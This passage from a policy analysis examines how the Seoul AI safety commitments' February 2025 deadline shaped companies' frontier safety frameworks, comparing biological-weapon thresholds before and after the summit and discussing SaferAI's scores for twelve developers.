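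Companies copied much of what their frameworks contain from earlier ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* describes how the structure spread. ARC Evals, now METR, set out the structure of a responsible scaling policy in September 2023 and helped Anthropic write the first one. OpenAI's framework of that December had a similar structure under a different name. Later companies had several published texts to copy from, which made a framework easier to write. But those texts had been available for more than a year, so imitation alone does not explain why so many companies copied them in the same month.

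The rival causes help explain why companies were willing to write frameworks and what they put in them, while the deadline best explains when they published. How much earlier they published because of it depends on the company. California's SB 53 would have required the largest developers to publish a framework by January 2026, so the deadline may have brought Meta's forward by about eleven months. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, had much less reason to expect a legal requirement and might never have published a framework without the deadline.

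### Why the frameworks covered biology

All three companies that had frameworks before Seoul had a biological threshold, or at least one that covered biological misuse. So did Magic, which published its framework before it signed. Eight companies published their first frameworks around or after the time they signed, and only five of those had a biological threshold, even on METR's generous count, which includes xAI's draft. Biological coverage was therefore less common after Seoul, the opposite of what one would expect if the commitments had drawn attention to biology.

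The reasons the companies gave do not suggest that Seoul influenced them either. Anthropic wrote in version 2.0 that it had chosen which capabilities to cover based on commissioned research, expert advice, forecasts and conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI listed five criteria for tracking a risk: it had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that biological and chemical weapons met all five. A company could have reached the same conclusion without the Seoul summit.

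Cohere's framework shows how little the Seoul commitments required, because it contains no biological threshold. It explicitly excluded radiological and nuclear risks and self-replicating models because Cohere considered the research on them immature. Stelling and colleagues quote this as one of the few explanations any company gave for leaving risks out. Cohere had also made the White House promise to test for CBRN risks, but that did not lead it to write a biological threshold either.

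The deadline still had an indirect effect. It is the best explanation for why Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft published frameworks, without which they would not have had public biological thresholds in February 2025. Biology was an obvious subject for the new frameworks because developers conventionally covered it.

### Three thresholds before and after Seoul

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow a more direct test of quality, because each had a text before Seoul and revised it afterwards.

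| Company | Wording before Seoul | Wording in the next major version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 and October 2024 | Access to the model would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", compared with search engines and textbooks | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons" |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 and February 2025 | "Significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats"; a separate level for experts and novel threats | Ability to "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with dual-use protocols, which substantially increases the ability to cause a mass-casualty event |
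| OpenAI, December 2023 and April 2025, High level | "Meaningfully improved assistance" that enables anyone with basic training to create a CBRN threat; or an expert can develop a novel threat | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats |

Anthropic's threshold became clearer and narrower. The first version described an increase in the risk of catastrophe through any kind of misuse, and an outsider would have had trouble deciding whether a model had caused such an increase. It also counted "enabling new methods of attack", which could include helping an expert design a novel weapon. Version 2.0 specified who receives help and with what, but it covered only people with basic technical training. Anthropic did not add a threshold for state programmes until March 2025, after the deadline.

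Anthropic also changed what had to happen after a model crossed the threshold. At first it promised not to deploy such a model until thorough red-teaming found no risk of catastrophe. Version 2.0 required only the ASL-3 safeguards, or temporary measures until those safeguards were ready. The new promise was weaker but more realistic, since no test can show that a risk is zero.

Google DeepMind's revision is the most relevant of the three, because the company published it six days before the Paris summit. The results were mixed. Version 2.0 added chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and replaced "severe harm" with the more concrete "mass casualty event". Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) emphasised stronger security, and the revised framework gave reasons for the security level it recommended and required a safety case before general release.

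But other parts became less exact. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms) grew sixfold, and after every three months of further training. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) said only that it intended to test them "regularly". The company had originally said that if a model reached the warning level before its safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold" deployment or development, or take extra steps to ensure no model crossed the threshold unprotected. In version 2.0, the response "may involve" a hold. The new version also dropped the level for experts and a short explanation of why help to amateurs was dangerous, although companies had agreed in Seoul to explain their thresholds. These changes made it easier for an outsider to tell what harm Google DeepMind had in mind, but not when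 it would test for the danger or whether it would stop.

OpenAI did not revise its framework until nine weeks after the deadline. It gave four reasons, none of them the Seoul commitments: stronger models needed more planning, it was releasing models more often, more companies were building advanced systems, and the field had gained experience.

The revision made the High threshold easier to assess by adding a dated baseline. But OpenAI removed the Medium level, which had covered help to experts with known threats and which its o1-preview model had reached in 2024, so no intermediate level showed how close a model was to High. OpenAI also removed one of the triggers for Critical, a model that enables anyone, even without basic training, to create a known CBRN threat. Zvi Mowshowitz had already complained in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the beta version was vague in several places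 and that its Critical thresholds seemed too high. The revision cleared up some of the vagueness but made Critical even harder to reach.

The deadline could plausibly have improved OpenAI's text in one way, through Meta's framework, which Meta published a week before the Paris summit and which partly informed OpenAI's five criteria. One criterion is that a harm must be impossible with existing tools. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as its example, and it uses the same baseline in its biological threshold. If the deadline led Meta to publish, and Meta's text helped OpenAI think about baselines, then the deadline contributed to the clearest gain in OpenAI's revision. But this chain of influence is long, and OpenAI might have added the baseline anyway.

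The earlier texts did not set a high standard. *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's comparison of UK government guidance with company policy, judged that Anthropic's original thresholds probably allowed more risk than the maximum range it used for comparison. It also noted that Anthropic sometimes defined acceptable risk relative to existing risk rather than in absolute terms. None of the three revisions stated how likely a biological attack would have to be before the company considered the risk intolerable.

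### SaferAI's scores

The most detailed study of the frameworks' quality is by Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, who assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria adapt risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. The researchers scored each company on each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored better than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. They published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

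Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Risk analysis and evaluation is the group most relevant to thresholds, because it covers how much risk a company accepts, how it measures that risk and what happens if safeguards fall short.

| Company | First framework | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before Seoul | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | Before Seoul | 33% | 28% |
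| G42 | After | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | After | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | Before Seoul | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | After | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | After | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | After | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | After | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | After | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | After | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | After | 8% | 5% |

A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The companies could therefore have written much better frameworks without inventing anything. But such a company would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four groups of criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet. If so, an earlier or later deadline would not have produced good thresholds, because no company knew how to write them.

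Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. In its August 2025 framework, xAI gave a figure of more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, also without a probability. Numerical thresholds for capability or risk were also rare, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for them. These details would let an outsider assess whether a company had breached its thresholds, which the companies had agreed in Seoul should be possible.

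The three companies that published before Seoul average 29% overall and the other nine about 16%, which could suggest that the deadline produced worse documents. But the gap is smaller on risk analysis and evaluation, at 23% to 15%. The five newcomers that wrote a biological threshold or something like one (Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) average 19%, and Meta scored higher than both Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

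These averages do not show what the deadline caused. They cover whole frameworks, including security, audits and the role of the board, so a company could have a good biological threshold and a poor score. The study also measured the presence of commitments, not their quality. As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company could score well for defining a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

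The study also scored later texts than those that existed at the time of the Seoul summit. It used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025, and re-scored xAI and Google DeepMind when they revised theirs that August and September. Google DeepMind's revision lowered several of its scores, so the average for the early publishers would probably have been higher a few months earlier. By then, all three early publishers had also had at least one chance to improve on a first attempt, unlike most of the newcomers.

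Early publishers differ from the rest in other ways. Anthropic and OpenAI build some of the most capable models, employ specialists in catastrophic risk and have faced public questions about it for years. They would probably write longer and more detailed frameworks than Cohere or Naver regardless of the deadline. Google DeepMind has similar advantages but scored below G42 and Meta, so the early group's high average depends on Anthropic and OpenAI.

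The study discloses that SaferAI had also helped with G42's framework, which SaferAI ranked third. G42 may have scored well because it followed good advice, or because its advisers and its judges shared the same idea of a good framework. The other eight newcomers average just under 15%, so this conflict of interest does not explain the gap. But other assessments rank companies differently. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies on safety using a broader range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

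Without the deadline, Microsoft would probably have had no framework in February 2025, like Mistral and Inflection. The deadline's effect on the newcomers should therefore be judged against having no framework, not against the frameworks of early publishers such as Anthropic. By that measure, a score of 18% is a modest improvement.

### Arguments for the deadline

Supporters can argue that the deadline set a minimum standard. By METR's count in March 2025, six of the nine companies that had joined the original three had capability thresholds, five had conditions for halting deployment and four had conditions for halting development. Most of the newcomers had therefore accepted in writing that a model could become too dangerous to release without safeguards. But a minimum standard is only useful if companies cannot lower it at will. In July 2026, according to Axios, outside reviewers accused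 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping their earlier promises to pause.

A more durable benefit is that companies' commitments can be compared. Stelling and colleagues argue that once one company makes a specific commitment, its competitors cannot easily claim that it is impractical. On 16 of their 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored highest. For example, G42 promised annual external audits, and Naver planned to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Without the deadline, there might have been no such examples to cite against larger companies. However, Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies further from the frontier can promise more because they face less pressure to keep their promises.

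Legislators could also build on the frameworks, as Dan Hendrycks had hoped when he called the commitments a foundation for domestic regulation. A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework, as California's now does, is easier to pass when large companies already have one. Anthropic had wanted this too, and described its October 2024 policy as a possible prototype for other companies and a source of insight for regulators. However, Anthropic's first policy predates Seoul, and legislators would have had at least three examples without the deadline. The deadline helped by showing that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft could accept the same kind of document.

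### Arguments against it

The Midas Project argued in February 2025 that companies had gained a reputation for safety without earning it. In its press release, Jimmy Pham called on governments and civil society to stop companies from "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" that they did not keep. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that voluntary promises can create the illusion that a company is acting when it has changed nothing. A framework published just before a summit is open to this suspicion, because ministers and journalists are likely to notice that it exists before anyone has time to read it closely.

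Several of the companies' frameworks were minimal or conditional. Cohere and Naver set no capability thresholds, xAI gave only example figures, and Google DeepMind made its adoption of its own protocols depend on what others did. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for a company's internal planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

It is less clear that haste made the frameworks weak. The six companies that published in February 2025 average 17.5% in SaferAI's study. Magic and Naver, which published in 2024 and had no need to hurry, scored 11% and 10%. The comparison is imperfect because the six include some very large companies, but it doesn't support the idea that a later deadline would have led to better frameworks. The companies that wrote weak frameworks had nearly nine months, and several could have copied more from their competitors.

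The wording of the promise is a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues recommend that voluntary commitments specify their goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months. The Seoul commitments set a date for publication but no such standard for the thresholds. Governments could have asked each company to state whom a model must not help to make a biological weapon, compared with what baseline, and how it would test for this. Each company could still have chosen its own answers, but readers could have seen on 10 February 2025 which companies had not given any.
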